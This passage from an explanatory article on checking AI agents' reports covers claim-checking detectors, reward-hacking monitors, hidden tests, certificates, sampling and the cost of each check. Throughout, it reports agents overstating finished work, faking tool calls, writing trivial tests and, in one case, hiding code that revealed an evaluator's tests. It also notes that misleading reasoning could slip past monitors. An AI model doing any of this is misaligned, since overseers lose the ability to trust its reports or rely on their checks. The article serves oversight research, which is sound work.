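In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". FaithDetector detected that the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button, but the baseline missed this. In another, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, and the human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file was there.

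The comparison shows that the whole procedure works better than a plain question, but it doesn't show which part causes the improvement. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that agents trained against the detector could learn to evade it.

Even a checker with the full log may rely on what the agent wrote in it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses LLM judges that look for cheating in agents' transcripts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when they saw only commands and results. A small detector that the researchers trained caught 83% with the reasoning and 9% without it. A version trained without reasoning caught 23%. An agent that wrote misleading reasoning might therefore escape many of these checks.

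The commands and results are better evidence if the software running the agent records them and the agent can't edit them. This matters because agents can fake tool calls, as OpenAI agents did during the Hugging Face attack.

### Tests and certificates

A test runs the agent's work, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of that work. The agent should not be able to edit the test, or it can make the test pass without fixing anything. It should not see the test either, or it can write a program that handles only the tested cases. It is safest to run the tests on a separate machine after the agent has finished. If the agent can submit repeatedly and learn the result each time, it can search for whatever passes. GPT-5.6 Sol went further by hiding code in its submissions that revealed METR's tests.

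Even a hidden test covers only the cases it includes. A program with a bug that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of passing 1,000 random tests.

The missed case is often ordinary. In a session that Yang, He and colleagues examined, a database needed the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported the work complete, but the code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

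A *certificate* is stronger evidence because a simple program can verify it completely. It is delivered with the answer, and could be the factors of a number or a proof in Lean, a formal language in which the computer checks every step. If the checking program is sound, a false claim will fail however long the actor searches.

The certificate covers only the written statement. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the actor can prove it, because the user forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The gap between the intended and the implemented target is now in the specification instead of the judge, and a person can at least read the specification.

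### Spot checks and criteria written in advance

A program can check a summary's length, the spelling of names and whether each figure appears in the source, but it can't certify that the summary is good, because it can't check whether the summary picked out what this reader needed. People disagree about that too. By Kohli's measure, panels of people were worth about four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the models, so human judgments are less uniform than the models' but still far from independent.

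People can't read everything, so they have to sample. If an agent completes 200 tasks and misreports 10 of them, a person who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one false report. The person should choose the sample after the work is finished, so the agent can't take more care with the tasks it expects someone to check.

Sampling also helps measure how far to trust an automatic judge. If a person re-examines 50 answers that the judge approved and finds 5 bad ones, the judge's approvals are wrong about 10% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each combination of judge and model, because a judge that scores one model accurately may score another too high. Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to find which mistakes the members of a panel share.

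Neither people nor models can check work consistently if the meaning of "finished" can be changed afterwards. OverclaimBench shows one way to settle it before running any agents. Smyth and colleagues first listed each planted defect with every line needed to spot it. They then confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and stopped reporting it once they removed it, so nobody could later decide that a defect an agent had missed was too obscure to count.

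For ordinary work, the person who will use the result is usually the best person to write the criteria. An actor that writes its own has a reason to make them easy, as the model in the MONA experiment did when ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. The criteria should state what must be delivered and the conditions it must work in. For example, the criterion "The plugin starts inside the real application" would have exposed the failure that the stand-in hid.

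Criteria written in advance can still be wrong, and the work often reveals what they left out. Someone other than the actor should then help revise them. The criteria also need to cover how the agent reports its work. If a developer penalises only false claims, an agent can do well by claiming very little. Yang, He and colleagues suggest testing for this with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate report should get the best score for reporting.

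### What each check costs

The studies measured different tasks, so the effects below show what each arrangement added in its own setting and do not rank them.

| Arrangement | Added cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, same model (Song) | One session | F1 of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the old session |
| Second reviewer from another family (Song) | None, if it replaces a second same-model review | 56.7% of planted errors found, against 42.7% |
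| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | Two more verdicts per item | Errors fell from about 8% to 6.7% |
| Nine judges (Kohli) | Eight more verdicts per item | 28.0% errors, against 28.2% for the best single judge |
| Claim-by-claim check of the log (Yang, He and colleagues) | A frontier model reads each report and log | 87% of false claims found, against 60% for a plain question |

Human checks cost far more than model judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for two model judges to score 2,000 answers, about 4 cents an answer. They estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 an answer. Belenky and colleagues put the cost of an LLM judge at about one cent per transcript and that of their small detector at roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Hidden tests and certificates cost little to run, but somebody has to write the tests or the specification.

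As a rough calculation, suppose one judge makes 80 errors in 1,000 verdicts and each verdict costs a cent. Adding two more frontier judges would cost $20 and, at the rate in the table, remove about 13 errors, or roughly $1.50 per error. People who reviewed all 1,000 answers without making mistakes would remove all 80 errors for $2,500 to $3,750, or about $31 to $47 per error. The panel removes the first 13 errors far more cheaply, but adding more judges with the same blind spots will do little about the other 67.
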